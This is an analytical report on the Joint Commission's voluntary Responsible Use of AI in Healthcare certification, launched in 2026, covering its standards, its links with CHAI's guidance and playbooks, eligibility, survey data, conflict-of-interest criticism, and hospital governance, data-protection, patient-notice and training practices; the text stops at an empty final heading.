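# The Joint Commission's certification for responsible use of AI in healthcare

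## What was launched, and by whom

Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH) is a voluntary certification for healthcare organizations in the United States. The Joint Commission, the country's largest accreditor of hospitals and other care providers, launched it on 1 June 2026. To earn it, an organization must show that it has the governance, safeguards, monitoring and staff education to use AI responsibly. Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a hospital network in New Jersey, announced in July that it was the first to earn the certification.

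The standards cover five areas, listed in the launch announcement that the trade magazine 24x7 carried almost in full. Two Joint Commission executives, Ken Grubbs and William Walders, described some of the content in a June interview with Healthcare Dive. Put together, the five are:

- governance: a formal structure for making decisions about AI, whose shape the organization chooses for itself;
- data management: protecting data, above all from unauthorized access;
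- risk and bias reduction: finding out, for instance, whether a tool works worse for some groups of patients than for others;
- monitoring, evaluation and validation: keeping a register of the AI products in use, tracking changes to them and watching their safety and performance;
- transparency, education and training, including training fitted to a person's role and to the particular use.

The Joint Commission certifies the organization under this programme. It does not validate or certify individual AI products, and the law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman (2026) notes that it does not rule on which uses of AI are appropriate. A patient at a certified hospital can assume that someone there is responsible for checking the AI tools, but the Joint Commission does not vouch for the accuracy of any particular tool.

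A health AI tool, in this setting, is software that uses predictive or generative methods in patient care, in the support of care or in healthcare administration. Three common kinds show the range:

- A note-drafting tool records the conversation between doctor and patient and turns it into a draft of the visit note, which the doctor corrects and signs. Its typical faults are leaving something out and putting in something nobody said.
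- A sepsis alert works on the vital signs and laboratory results in the electronic record. It estimates the risk that a patient is developing sepsis, a reaction to infection that can kill quickly, and warns staff when the estimate passes a threshold. It can miss a case, or go off so often that nurses stop looking.
- A billing coder takes the finished record and proposes the codes that the hospital sends to the insurer. A wrong code costs somebody money and can leave a false diagnosis on file.

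Each organization largely decides how far its AI oversight should extend. Walders told Healthcare Dive that people had asked whether the AI in the laundry's washing machines had to go through governance. He said no for the washing machine and "Yeah, probably" for a CT scanner, because the Joint Commission is concerned with AI where it overlaps with safety and quality. The sepsis alert clearly meets that test, as does the note-drafting tool, since the next doctor will rely on the note. The billing coder is less clear, and a hospital that considered only bedside risk might leave it off the register. That would be too narrow a reading, because the Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI's *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, the non-binding September 2025 guidance that preceded the certification, includes streamlining administration among the uses of AI tools in healthcare.

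### The Joint Commission, accreditation and Medicare

The Joint Commission, founded in 1951, is an independent nonprofit based in Illinois. It says it evaluates more than 23,000 healthcare organizations and programmes across the country (Joint Commission, 2025). Jonathan Perlin, the physician who led it through the launch, retires at the end of 2026. Its chief operating officer, James Merlino, takes over on 1 January 2027, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *15 Joint Commission moves in 2026* (2026).

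Joint Commission is known mostly for accreditation, a finding that a whole organization meets general standards. Its *Hospital Accreditation Survey Process Guide* is 629 pages long, with modules on the governing body, nursing, pharmacy, surgery, infection control and discharge planning, and checklists for kitchens and fire drills. It has no separate module for AI. Surveyors arrive unannounced. They interview staff and patients, read documents and watch care being given, in every place where the hospital treats people. An accredited organization goes through this at least once every three years.

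Certification is a narrower finding by an outside body that an organization meets standards for one programme or activity. The Joint Commission has offered it since 2002, mostly for the care of particular conditions, and its *Certification Fact Sheet* lists programmes for heart disease, cancer and wound care, among many others. A stroke or wound-care programme has its own team and patient group. The AI certification also covers a single activity, but AI use has no such team or group because it runs through the entire organization, from note-drafting tools in the clinics to sepsis alerts on the wards and billing coding tools in the finance office.

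Accreditation also has a legal use that explains much of the Joint Commission's influence. To receive payment from Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, a hospital must meet federal health and safety rules known as Conditions of Participation. By default, a state agency inspects the hospital on the federal government's behalf. The hospital can instead choose a survey by a private accreditor whose programme the government has approved as at least equal to its own rules. If the hospital passes, Medicare "deems" it to have met the federal conditions, a standing called deemed status.

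Accreditation is voluntary and Medicare does not require it, according to a memorandum of 16 June from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS, 2026), which runs the programme. CMS has approved nine accreditors, including the Joint Commission, and together they survey more than 9,000 providers a year, according to a CMS fact sheet (2026). The Joint Commission's *Federal Deemed Status Fact Sheet* lists hospitals, critical access hospitals, rural health clinics, surgical centres, hospices and home health agencies as eligible for deemed status.

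The AI certification does not give a hospital deemed status, which comes from an approved accreditation programme. Whether a hospital holds the certification therefore has no effect on its standing with Medicare. Readers who know the Joint Commission for accreditation, its main business, could easily miss this difference.

The Medicare role does not prove that accreditors' checks are sound. CMS has found accreditors warning facilities about surveys that should be unannounced, and selling consulting services to the facilities they inspect, often just before the inspection. Some providers kept their accreditation after Medicare or Medicaid had removed them over quality and safety. CMS makes these criticisms of accreditors as a group and does not single out the Joint Commission. Its new rule, published two weeks after the AI certification, restricts the consulting and has CMS observe surveys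 directly. The rule takes effect in June 2027.

### CHAI

The Joint Commission's partner on AI is the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a nonprofit that clinicians founded to build agreement on what makes health AI trustworthy. Membership is open to anyone. When the two bodies announced their partnership in June 2025, Joint Commission said CHAI had 3,000 member organizations, including academic medical centres, rural health systems, technology companies, start-ups and patient advocates. The members therefore include both firms that sell health AI tools and hospitals that buy them. The firms bring technical knowledge, but they also have a commercial interest in how demanding the requirements are.

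The partners planned a set of playbooks, a set of tools and a certification. CHAI was to contribute its consensus on good practice, and the Joint Commission was to contribute its experience with standards and its reach. The partnership has produced three documents that people confuse. The partners issued the 2025 guidance jointly, and it is not binding. The playbooks are CHAI's practical guides to AI governance, released days before the certification. The certification standards belong to the Joint Commission, and an organization has to meet only those to be certified.

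CHAI's chief executive, Brian Anderson, called the playbooks and the certification "tightly aligned". Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* goes further, describing the playbooks as the framework for achieving certification. But the playbooks and the standards are different texts. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* lists eight elements in the playbooks, compared with five areas in the standards. Working through all eight elements prepares a hospital for a certification review but does not replace it.

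### Who may apply

Applicants do not need Joint Commission accreditation, although Joint Commission requires it for most of its certifications. A hospital that uses a rival accreditor or relies on state inspection can therefore apply.

Published accounts conflict on which kinds of organization may apply. The announcement as published in 24x7 first mentions recognition for "US healthcare organizations and health systems", but its body limits this to hospitals, critical access hospitals and health systems. A critical access hospital is a small rural hospital with a special Medicare status and at most 25 inpatient beds. Healthcare Innovation lists the same three types. MedWrench's *Joint Commission Releases Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare Certification* (2026), dated 29 June, has the same passage but replaces the list with "organizations in the U.S." Fierce Healthcare reported on launch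 day that any healthcare organization may apply.

The Healthcare Dive interview suggests the wider reading of eligibility. Walders said the Joint Commission had tested its draft against the needs of a clinic in Oklahoma that buys an ultrasound machine with AI in it because it needs ultrasound. "Does this work for them? And it needs to," he said. After that exercise, the Joint Commission dropped an early idea of prescribing who should sit on the governance body, because in a very small organization the chief operating officer may also be the person who fixes the boiler. It would be odd to test the draft against the needs of clinics and then exclude them. But Walders was discussing design, not eligibility, and the clinic he had in mind could belong to a health system.

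The conflict makes no difference to hospitals of any size, since every version includes them, but it matters to free-standing clinics, nursing homes and independent physician groups. The wider reading seems likelier, but these organizations would do well to ask the Joint Commission whether they are eligible before spending money on preparation.

### How much AI physicians and hospitals use

Perlin justified the launch by saying that more than 80% of physicians now use AI in professional settings. His figure matches a survey by the American Medical Association, the country's largest physicians' association, which questioned 1,692 doctors between 15 January and 2 February for its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026). ("Augmented intelligence" is the association's preferred name for AI.) Its press office wrote that 81% of physicians use AI in their practices, more than double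 the 38% in 2023.

The survey's breakdown supports a weaker claim, because the 81% covers "any awareness or use" and includes physicians who did not know which AI tools their practice offered.

| Physicians' answers | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI for at least one listed purpose | 38% | 48% | 72% |
| Unsure what their practice offers | not an option | 18% | 9% |
| No use | 62% | 34% | 19% |

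Use nearly doubled in three years, from 38% to 72%, on a like-for-like comparison. That is still a very fast change, and the Joint Commission's case for acting hardly depends on the nine points this comparison leaves out. Some of the rise may come from changes to the survey, because the association lengthened its list of purposes from 15 to 17 between the last two surveys and began to count partly completed forms. Physicians also reported their own use, and nobody checked their answers against what their hospitals had installed.

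Physicians use AI mainly for reading and paperwork. The most common use, at 39%, is summarizing medical research and standards of care, up from 13% in 2024. 28% use AI to document billing codes, charts or visit notes, a category that includes both note-drafting and billing tools. Only 17% use it to assist diagnosis. The closest category to sepsis alerts is predicting health risks and treatment outcomes. Among physicians who thought this use relevant to their work, about four in ten already used AI for it or expected to by the end of 2026. Hospitals run sepsis alerts in the background, so doctors may not count them as AI they use.

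About 88% of the same physicians said that, for them to adopt a tool, it was important that a trusted entity validate its safety and efficacy and monitor it over time. The certification only partly meets that wish, because the Joint Commission checks whether the hospital validates and monitors its tools but does not evaluate the tools itself.

Figures for hospitals come from smaller surveys with looser questions. Garewal (2026), in *U.S. Hospitals Race to Adapt as Generative AI Takes Hold*, cites a poll of executives at 120 health systems by the research firm Eliciting Insights, in which 75% had at least one AI tool or planned to get one, and half already used three or more. Note-taking tools were the most common, at 68%. A 2025 survey of 519 finance leaders by the Healthcare Financial Management Association found that 80% of health systems were exploring, piloting or implementing generative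 AI for billing and the rest of the revenue cycle. A later survey involving the same association put actual use at 37%, rising to 48% among large systems. These later figures are the better guide to how many hospitals use such a tool, since the 80% includes systems that were only exploring the technology.

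## How the requirements were written

The Joint Commission began work on AI requirements in September 2024, about 20 months before it launched the certification. That month it met with representatives of groups from across healthcare to identify the themes that guidance on AI should address. It also surveyed the hospitals and health systems it accredits, including critical access hospitals and outpatient clinics, about what they would find useful. *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, the guidance the Joint Commission and CHAI issued in 2025, mentions both steps in its background but does not list the attendees, give the number of survey responses or describe what respondents asked for. The launch announcement, as published by MedWrench, adds only that the Joint Commission convened "more than 20 key coalitions and groups" before issuing the guidance.

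### From the first meeting to the 2025 guidance

The Joint Commission also reviewed existing AI frameworks, and the guidance names four, none of which is binding on hospitals. The AI Risk Management Framework comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, and applies to any industry. Under it, an organization should govern its AI, map where and how it uses it, measure the risks and manage them. The National Academy of Medicine's AI Code of Conduct is a set of principles for health AI. A bipartisan task force of the House of Representatives wrote the third, a report advising Congress on AI policy. The fourth is CHAI's own framework. CHAI also contributed to the Academy's code, which the two organizations had agreed to work on together, according to HIT Consultant.

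The Joint Commission and CHAI announced their partnership in June 2025, with the first guidance promised for that autumn (Joint Commission, 2025). The guidance came out on 17 September and has seven elements, written almost entirely as things organizations "should" do. Fierce Healthcare observed that it gave hospitals few specifics on how to carry out the principles (*CHAI and Joint Commission release guiding document for health systems using AI*). CHAI's Brian Anderson told the outlet that publishing this early would be a "forcing function" for feedback.

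The feedback was to shape the playbooks. The Joint Commission would then base the certification on "the final set of playbooks", according to a press release quoted in Healthcare Innovation's *Joint Commission, CHAI Publish Guidance on AI Development* (2025). The American Hospital Association's notice *Joint Commission unveils first AI guidance* (2025) gave the end of 2025 as the target for a playbook.

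### The playbooks

A Joint Commission spokesperson told Fierce Healthcare that CHAI was directing the playbooks' content. Anderson said CHAI would sort its working groups by type and size of organization, with some for federally qualified health centres, the publicly funded clinics that treat many low-income patients.

CHAI's *Cross-Cutting Work Groups*, the project's web page, lists three workshops, on 27 August, 3 September and 10 September. It gives no year, but it must have been 2025, because the project began that year and the playbooks came out the following May. All three therefore took place before the guidance came out. Hospitals outside CHAI's circle could comment through an online form and join later sessions, but only after the discussion had begun.

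CHAI released the playbooks on 27 May 2026, nearly five months after the original target. CHAI (2026) credits more than 150 health AI leaders and more than 100 healthcare organizations, from academic medical centres to community health centres. In CHAI's *Governance Playbook Spotlight* (2026), Christopher Lee, a nurse at UCLA Health who took part, described open sessions where people could challenge the drafts. He said one result was that the text on who should be represented in AI governance explicitly names nurses. Lee had no complaints, but CHAI published the interview to promote the playbooks.

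There are eight playbooks in four domains. Policy, organizational structures and organizational resources have one playbook each. The fourth domain, organizational processes, has five: managing a tool over its lifetime, assessing risk and impact, managing data, dealing with outside suppliers, and education and feedback. CHAI's *AI Governance in Community Health* (2026), a set of slides for clinics in New York, lists first steps and ready-made tools for each playbook.

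A hospital planning to buy a sepsis alert could start with CHAI's draft intake questionnaire. It could then rate the alert low, medium or high on a series of risk factors, such as how close the tool is to the patient and whether an expert always reviews the output before anyone acts. It could ask the vendor for a model card, a short standard document in which a developer states a tool's purpose, testing, limits and known biases. For the contract, it could borrow from sample AI clauses from two large health systems, Mercy and Kaiser Permanente. The 2025 guidance also mentions the model card, but for most of this purchase it gives questions for the vendor, and the hospital must write its own forms.

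CHAI told Healthcare Dive that it would keep gathering feedback on the playbooks and planned to extend them to others in the sector, such as insurers.

### The field review and the launch

The Joint Commission put its standards through a field review, in which it asks organizations to comment on requirements before they take effect. Ken Grubbs told Healthcare Dive that reviewers gave feedback on how much work the certification would require, and that the Joint Commission made changes as a result. He did not say how many organizations replied or what they objected to. William Walders described only one change, leaving the make-up of the governance body open, and he said it came from staff discussions, so it is not known what changed because of the outside reviewers.

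The certification launched on 1 June, five days after the playbooks came out. That is far too little time to draft standards, send them out for comment and revise them, so The Joint Commission must have worked from unfinished playbooks or written its standards alongside them. CHAI now says the playbooks "directly informed" the certification. This is a looser claim than the original promise to base the certification on the final playbooks, and it fits the dates better.

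The texts already seem to differ. The playbooks list nurses among those who should have a voice in governance, while the Joint Commission decided not to prescribe roles. CHAI's slides mark training in the particular use of a tool as a "must have", and general AI literacy and role-specific training as "nice to have". Walders said the certification includes both role-specific and use-specific training, so a hospital that did only what CHAI marks as essential could fall short at a review.

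### What is public

The Joint Commission's announcements name the five areas and describe the programme in general terms, but do not include the wording of the standards. The Joint Commission keeps the requirements for its certification programmes in a manual called E-dition, according to its newsletter on the January 2026 update (Joint Commission, 2025). Since March 2026 it has announced changes through a news channel it describes as exclusively for organizations it has accredited, certified or verified. A hospital that uses a rival accreditor would probably have to ask for the text before it could judge whether to apply.

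Tonoc Bonilla (2026), an attorney at the law firm HortySpringer, writes that the standards address whether an organization protects patient data from unauthorized access or theft, trains staff on the AI tools it uses, and has a written, organization-wide AI policy. The policy must define which tools are governed and which uses are permitted or prohibited, and it must fit with existing policies. Digital Health Insights' *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification* (2026) adds a plan for finding and reducing bias, and support for patient transparency, consent and education. Grubbs mentioned a register of AI products. These summaries do not show what evidence a reviewer accepts or how many shortcomings an organization can have and still be certified.

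The phrase "unauthorized access or theft" also appears in the 2025 guidance, so the standards may have adopted some of the guidance's language, though not necessarily all of it. The guidance tells organizations to encrypt all patient data in storage and in transit. CHAI's slides on the playbooks qualify this with "when possible", and the public descriptions of the standards do not mention encryption. Encrypting the data is sensible either way, but the guidance does not prove that the certification requires it.

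### How the three documents match

The Joint Commission and CHAI say that their documents align as a whole, but their announcements do not match individual elements. Every match below is therefore an inference from titles and published descriptions, with the reasons in the last column.

| 2025 guidance | Playbooks | Certification area | Grounds for the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI policies and governance structures | AI policy; organizational structures; organizational resources | Governance | Similar titles, except for resources |
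| 2. Patient privacy and transparency | Data management and use; education, training and feedback | Data management; transparency, education and training | Content only: privacy goes with data, disclosure with transparency |
| 3. Data security and data use protections | Data management and use; third party management | Data management | Similar titles and some shared wording |
| 4. Ongoing quality monitoring | Lifecycle management and use; third party management | Monitoring, evaluation and validation | Similar subject |
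| 5. Voluntary, blinded reporting of AI safety events | Internal incident reporting only, under lifecycle management and feedback | None named | No clear match |
| 6. Risk and bias assessment | Risk and impact assessments | Risk and bias reduction | Similar titles |
| 7. Education and training | Education, training and feedback | Transparency, education and training | Similar titles |

The second row is the least tidy, but the account from Hackensack Meridian Health, the first certified organization, supports it. That account lists patient privacy with data safeguards, and patient education with transparency. The playbook on resources covers budgets and staffing, which are not a separate element in the guidance. The playbook on third parties gathers advice about vendors that the guidance spreads across several elements.

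### Blinded incident reporting

Suppose an update causes a note-drafting tool to drop drug allergies from some visit notes, and one hospital notices and corrects the problem. Other hospitals using the same tool will hear of it only if somebody tells them, and a hospital that fears a lawsuit or bad publicity may prefer to say nothing.

The fifth element of the guidance addresses this problem by calling for organizations to have a process for reporting AI safety events confidentially to an independent body, which can pass on the lesson without naming the hospital. The guidance suggests using existing channels where possible, such as Patient Safety Organizations, the federally listed bodies that already collect confidential reports of errors. It also mentions the Joint Commission's own process for serious incidents and a registry that CHAI was then planning.

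The public record does not show whether the certification standards keep this element. Grubbs and Walders did not mention it to Healthcare Dive, Tonoc Bonilla and Digital Health Insights do not include it in their descriptions of the standards, and Hackensack does not list it among the domains on which the Joint Commission evaluated the organization. These accounts are all short, however, and the monitoring area could include such a requirement without their mentioning it. According to CHAI's slides, the playbooks call for an incident reporting process and a channel for staff concerns, but the slides do not mention sending reports outside the organization.

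Reporting is meant to be voluntary, so a certification could hardly compel it, but it could require a hospital to have a reporting process and leave its use optional, much as the guidance does. If the standards don't require this, a certified hospital could find the fault in the note-drafting tool, fix it for its own patients, warn no one else and still meet every requirement. An applicant should ask the Joint Commission whether the standards require a reporting process.

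### The objection to CHAI

Most of CHAI's members are companies. A set of CHAI slides shows that 75% of members define themselves as "industry", and that 24% of those are start-ups. In a membership of 3,000, that is about 2,250 industry members, including about 540 start-ups. CHAI also has more than 200 health systems and more than 100 professional and patient groups as members. Not all of the industry members sell AI to hospitals, since the category seems to include insurers.

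Critics raised the problem well before the certification existed. According to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*, Republican lawmakers wrote to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in June 2024 about its links with CHAI, objecting mostly to the involvement of companies such as Google and Microsoft. In October 2025, two senior federal health officials, Jim O'Neill and Marty Makary, asked in the Washington Examiner's *Harnessing AI to make America healthy again* why government would leave regulation "up to the companies that profit from it". Shawn Griffin, head of the accreditor URAC, extended the criticism to hospitals, saying that hospitals and vendors with money at stake in AI face inherent conflicts of interest (OR Manager, 2025). URAC had just launched its own AI accreditation, so Griffin also had a commercial interest.

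CHAI's funding and leadership come from a mix of organizations. Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems, disruptors back AI nonprofit* lists Amazon, CVS Health, Google and Microsoft as its industry founding partners in 2024, and many large health systems as founders. Amazon has reportedly not renewed its membership since. Gizmodo's *Inside the AI Healthcare Coalition That the Trump Admin Hates* reports that founding partners automatically get a place on an advisory board, which answers to the directors. The first board of directors had nine members, including leaders from Duke and Stanford. CHAI (2024) announced that the board's chair was John Halamka, president of Mayo Clinic Platform, the clinic's data and AI business. CHAI's slides also list support from several charitable foundations. These sources don't show how much of CHAI's money comes from companies that sell AI, which is the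 figure that would matter most.

Anderson replies that CHAI does not regulate anyone. He says it brings hospitals, companies and patient advocates together to work out good practice, and that they often disagree. He also told Gizmodo that each company gets only one seat in a working group and that start-ups outnumber the big technology firms. The one-seat rule limits what Google or Microsoft can do alone, but it does less to counter an interest that vendors of every size share, such as keeping the demands on vendors light. The argument that CHAI is only a convener is also somewhat weaker now that the Joint Commission has based a certification partly on CHAI's work.

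Some of the criticism no longer applies. In 2024 CHAI planned a network of laboratories to test health AI tools, and start-ups had reason to worry that a body backed by their largest competitors would judge their products. CHAI has since scrapped the laboratories, and the certification does not involve judging products.

The published texts also include terms that seem to go against vendors' interests. The guidance advises hospitals to reserve the right to audit vendors' compliance with data agreements and to impose penalties for breaches. The playbooks add exit clauses and disclosure about training data. A smaller conflict of interest is more visible. The guidance recommends CHAI's own model card and points to its registry, and CHAI says that its "Governance Platform Partners" will map to the playbooks' controls so that health systems can identify matching "solutions". Companies in that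 programme can use the playbooks to sell governance software.

CHAI's influence on the certification is indirect, because the Joint Commission owns the standards and ran the field review. Outsiders cannot measure that influence while the wording of the standards is not public. The Joint Commission could answer much of the objection by publishing the standards and the comments it received on the draft.

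## Governance, data protection, patient disclosure and staff training

Public accounts of the certification standards give only a sentence or two on each area, while the 2025 guidance and the playbooks go into much more detail. An applicant can treat the standards as a short list of requirements, and the guidance and playbooks as advice on how to meet them. The Joint Commission seems to intend this, since Ken Grubbs told Healthcare Dive that the certification sets out principles for safe use and lets organizations "determine what that looks like".

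### Policy and people

The standards require a written policy, which has to define the tools it governs. A policy on "AI bought for clinical use" would miss any AI that came with software the hospital already owned. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *AI Governance* lists explicitly defining "governable AI" among the minimum duties of a governance group.

In the 2025 guidance, Joint Commission and CHAI say the policies should cover how the hospital reviews, introduces and uses AI tools, as well as its ethical standards, safety and risk, data and privacy, and fair access. The playbooks are more practical. In its slides on them, CHAI advises a hospital to list the AI tools it already uses, draft a tiered acceptable-use policy, name an owner for it and review it every year. Starting with the list is sensible, because a hospital that writes its rules first may ban a tool its clinics depend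 on.

Hospitals can draw on existing policies and templates when writing an AI policy. The American Medical Association's *How to develop AI policies that work for your organization's needs* lists existing policies to check first, including those on informed consent, patient safety reporting and vendor contracting. The Kansas Health Institute's *Companion to the AI Use Policy Template for Hospitals* (2026) explains a template section by section, with rural hospitals in mind.

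The standards also require a formal structure for making decisions about AI. According to the 2025 guidance, this need not be a separate team, as long as somebody is responsible for choosing, introducing and overseeing the tools. The guidance suggests involving executives and compliance, IT, cybersecurity, patient safety and clinical staff, along with people who reflect the needs of patients and caregivers. A small hospital could meet that description by adding AI to its existing quality committee's agenda.

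Large health systems differ on whether to have a separate AI committee, according to the American Hospital Association's *Avoiding Missteps* (2026). CommonSpirit Health, which has 150 hospitals, relies on a 25-member committee spanning technology, clinical care, ethics, mission and finance, which has turned down 17 proposed uses. Intermountain Health, which has 33 hospitals, decided against a separate committee and instead added responsibility for AI to the charter of every existing board committee. Its review teams aim to approve or reject each idea within 30 days. Speed matters because a committee that takes six months gives staff a reason to bypass it.

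The guidance also calls for at least one designated person with technology expertise, "ideally in AI if available", to lead the work. CHAI suggests a chief AI officer or equivalent. Public accounts of the standards do not mention a lead, but a hospital should still name one, because a committee that meets once a month cannot respond promptly when a ward's sepsis alert stops working.

Finally, the guidance recommends that hospitals have a way to "regularly" inform their boards about their use of AI, its results, and possible problems, but it does not specify how often. The published accounts of the standards do not mention board reports.

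### Knowing which tools are in use

A hospital needs to know which AI tools it uses to apply its policy to them. Grubbs described a register of AI products as part of the certification, and the playbooks make an inventory the first step in writing a policy, with a separate list for vendors' AI. The 2025 guidance does not explicitly recommend an inventory. Its closest equivalent is an "AI dashboard", listed among monitoring tasks, so a hospital that prepared using only the guidance could reach its review without an inventory.

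The public descriptions don't specify what an entry should contain. At a minimum, it would have to identify the tool and its version, the vendor, the purpose, the patient data it receives, its risk rating and the date of the last check. It should also name the person responsible for the tool, because otherwise nobody has to act when a check is overdue.

*Implementing AI in Academic Medicine* cites a 2025 survey by the company Censinet and CHIME, an association of health IT executives. In that survey, 84% of US health systems had some form of AI steering committee, but only 10% maintained an automated inventory of the tools running in clinical settings. The 10% excludes hospitals that keep a spreadsheet by hand, which may be adequate for a dozen tools but would hardly be adequate for the 260 on CommonSpirit's dashboard. According to CHAI's slides, which give no source, fewer than 30% of health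 systems have a formal governance framework. If both figures are roughly right, many health systems have a committee but no formal framework.

The inventory also has to include AI that the hospital didn't think of as a separate purchase. The guidance extends oversight to tools the hospital buys, tools it builds and "AI-embedded tools", which are products with AI built in. For example, a CT scanner with built-in AI is ordered as a scanner and handled by the radiology department, and nobody fills in an AI form for it.

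### Patient data and vendor contracts

Many health AI tools send patient data to an outside company. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) is the main federal law on what hospitals and their contractors may do with identifiable patient information. The 2025 guidance uses three strengths of wording on this subject, and hospitals should distinguish between them.

The strongest wording is "must", used for compliance with HIPAA, which the law already requires. The hospital signs a business associate agreement, a contract that limits what the vendor may do with patient information and requires the vendor to protect it. The hospital also applies the "minimum necessary" standard, under which the vendor receives only the data that the task needs. For example, a note-drafting tool needs the conversation and perhaps the medication list, but not ten years of billing history.

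The guidance uses a weaker "should" for security measures, which include encryption, strict limits on who can see the data, regular security assessments and a plan for responding to breaches. It also lists audits of access logs, the automatic records of who opened which data and when. An audit can reveal that an employee looked up a neighbour's records, or that a vendor's account downloaded far more records than the tool could use.

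Contract terms on data use get the weakest wording of all, because hospitals only "should consider" them. The suggested terms are:

- a definition of what the vendor may do with exported data, and a ban on everything else;
- a limit on the amount of data that leaves the hospital;
- a ban on re-identification, which means working out who the people in anonymous data are;
- a duty on the vendor to meet the hospital's security requirements;
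- a right for the hospital to audit the vendor and penalize breaches.

The guidance adds that the definition of permitted uses could also cover the tool's outputs, data on its local performance, and making money from the data. CHAI's slides repeat the main terms and add oversight of the vendor's subcontractors.

"Should consider" is too weak for these terms, because a contract matters most where HIPAA stops applying. HIPAA does not cover data that a hospital has properly de-identified, so it does not prevent a vendor from selling that data or training its next product on it. A hospital can de-identify data through Safe Harbor, by removing a fixed list of identifiers such as names, street addresses and exact dates, or through Expert Determination, in which a qualified specialist finds that the risk of identifying anyone is very small.

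Patients can also be re-identified from de-identified records. If a record describes someone with a rare disease, an unusual job and a serious accident in a particular year, a person who remembers the newspaper story, or who holds another database with the same details, may be able to identify the patient. This remains possible even if the contract bans re-identification, but the ban puts the vendor in breach if it tries, and audit rights give the hospital some chance of finding out. Without those terms, the hospital would have to rely on state law or the vendor's goodwill.

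In the American Medical Association's 2026 survey, 86% of physicians said assurances about data privacy were important for adopting AI, slightly fewer than said the same about validation of the tools.

Hospitals can borrow much of the contract wording they need from the *AI Third Party Risk Guide* (2026) by the Health Sector Coordinating Council, a healthcare cybersecurity group. The guide has sample language for commercial contracts and business associate agreements, as well as questions to put to vendors. *AI in Healthcare* (2026), from the law firm Morgan Lewis, advises organizations to establish their legal authority to use data before they deploy a system. A hospital that later switches a tool off may not be able to get back what the vendor has already learned from the data.

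A customer can insist on these terms, as CommonSpirit did when it renegotiated the contract for its note-drafting tool. The vendor could not meet its requirements on the use of patient data, so CommonSpirit's committee dropped the vendor. However, a system with 150 hospitals has unusual bargaining power.

### The earlier certification for health data

The Joint Commission already had a voluntary certification covering part of this area, called Responsible Use of Health Data. It announced the certification in December 2023 and opened it to applications from US hospitals on 1 January 2024 (The Joint Commission, 2023). The certification covers secondary use of patient data, meaning use beyond clinical care, such as improving operations, making discoveries or developing algorithms. At the time, nearly 85% of US hospitals could export their patient data for reporting and analysis, but they had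 no standard approach to using de-identified data.

Its requirements cover six areas: the de-identification process, data controls, limitations on use, algorithm validation, patient transparency and the oversight structure. The announcement does not detail the requirements in each area. The principles come from a framework that the Health Evolution Forum, a group of health industry leaders, wrote for using de-identified data to develop algorithms and products.

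The health data certification covers the hospital's role as a source of data, while the AI certification covers its role as a user of tools. A single product can involve both. When a note-drafting vendor uses a recording only to write the note, the recording serves the patient's own care, but keeping it to improve the product is secondary use, which the patient has probably never heard of. The 2025 guidance recommends that hospitals consider adopting the health data framework, and CHAI lists the health data certification among its resources, but no published account describes that certification as a condition of the AI certification.

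### Telling patients

Under the 2025 guidance, hospitals should notify patients "when appropriate" that AI directly affects their care, and tell them how it may use their data. They should obtain consent "where and when relevant". Neither the guidance nor the account of the standards in Digital Health Insights explains when notice is appropriate or consent is relevant. CHAI advises hospitals to identify which consent requirements apply to their uses of AI. In effect, each hospital decides when to notify patients and seek consent, subject to its state's law.

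The phrase "directly affects care" is not a very good guide to where that line should go. Taken literally, it makes the sepsis alert the strongest case for asking permission, because the alert can change a patient's treatment within minutes. But asking makes little sense when the patient may be too ill to answer and a refusal would mean turning off a safety check. A general notice at admission seems enough.

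The note-drafting tool affects treatment less directly, but it records a private conversation, and some patients will hold back if they know a company is processing what they say. The hospital should tell patients about it before the recording starts and let them refuse without losing the appointment. The billing coder has no direct effect on care, so a line in the hospital's privacy information would probably be enough.

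Hackensack Meridian Health, the first certified organization, tells patients that they can ask their care team to explain how AI may support their care. This statement appears in a summary that the hospital network labels "AI generated", though according to the main text, training prepares staff to give such explanations. The right to ask is useful, but mostly to patients who already suspect that AI is involved. Under the guidance, hospitals should raise the subject themselves when AI directly affects care, so a hospital that relied only on patients asking would not meet it.

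### Training staff

General AI literacy is knowledge that applies to any AI tool. For example, a nurse learns that a system can produce a fluent sentence that is false, and that a tool developed on younger patients may do worse with older ones. Training for one tool is narrower. Before using a note-drafting tool, a doctor needs to know how to start and stop the recording, which mistakes the tool tends to make, how to correct them, and whom to tell if the same mistake keeps coming back.

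The 2025 guidance gives training on specific tools priority over general AI literacy. At a minimum, a hospital should define and document how users will get information about a tool and training for their role. It should also decide which tools require training before first use and which require regular refreshers. Hospitals "should consider" AI literacy programmes for all staff. The playbooks also put tool-specific training first, though the certification may require more than that. Hackensack Meridian provides both role-specific training and general AI literacy training.

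That order makes sense if money is short, but tool training reaches only the people who use an approved tool. For an employee who opens a public chatbot on a phone, general literacy is the only preparation.

Staff also need to know that the policy exists, and recent surveys suggest that most know little about it. Wolters Kluwer (2026) surveyed 518 healthcare professionals in December 2025, half of them providers and half administrators. Only 29% of the providers and 17% of the administrators were aware of their organization's main AI policies. The administrators' result is more surprising because they were three times as likely as providers to be actively involved in writing such policies (30% versus 9%).

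Other surveys have found very similar numbers. Healthcare Dive's *Hackensack Meridian Health first to earn Joint Commission's responsible health AI certification* (2026) cites a Wolters Kluwer report in which 27% of clinicians said they knew how their organizations were addressing AI governance. Yesil (2026), in *Daily AI Use Exposes Hospital Policy Deficit*, writes that 28% of doctors report clear institutional policies. Yesil doesn't name the survey, but it is probably the one Vaidya (2026) covered a day earlier in *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows*.

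These figures confirm each other less than they appear to, because they answer different questions and two of them come from the same company. A doctor may be unaware of a good policy, or may know the policy and find it unclear. None of the surveys measures how many hospitals have no policy. The distinction makes little difference to patients, because a rule their doctor has never heard of doesn't protect them.

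### A note-drafting tool, from request to first use

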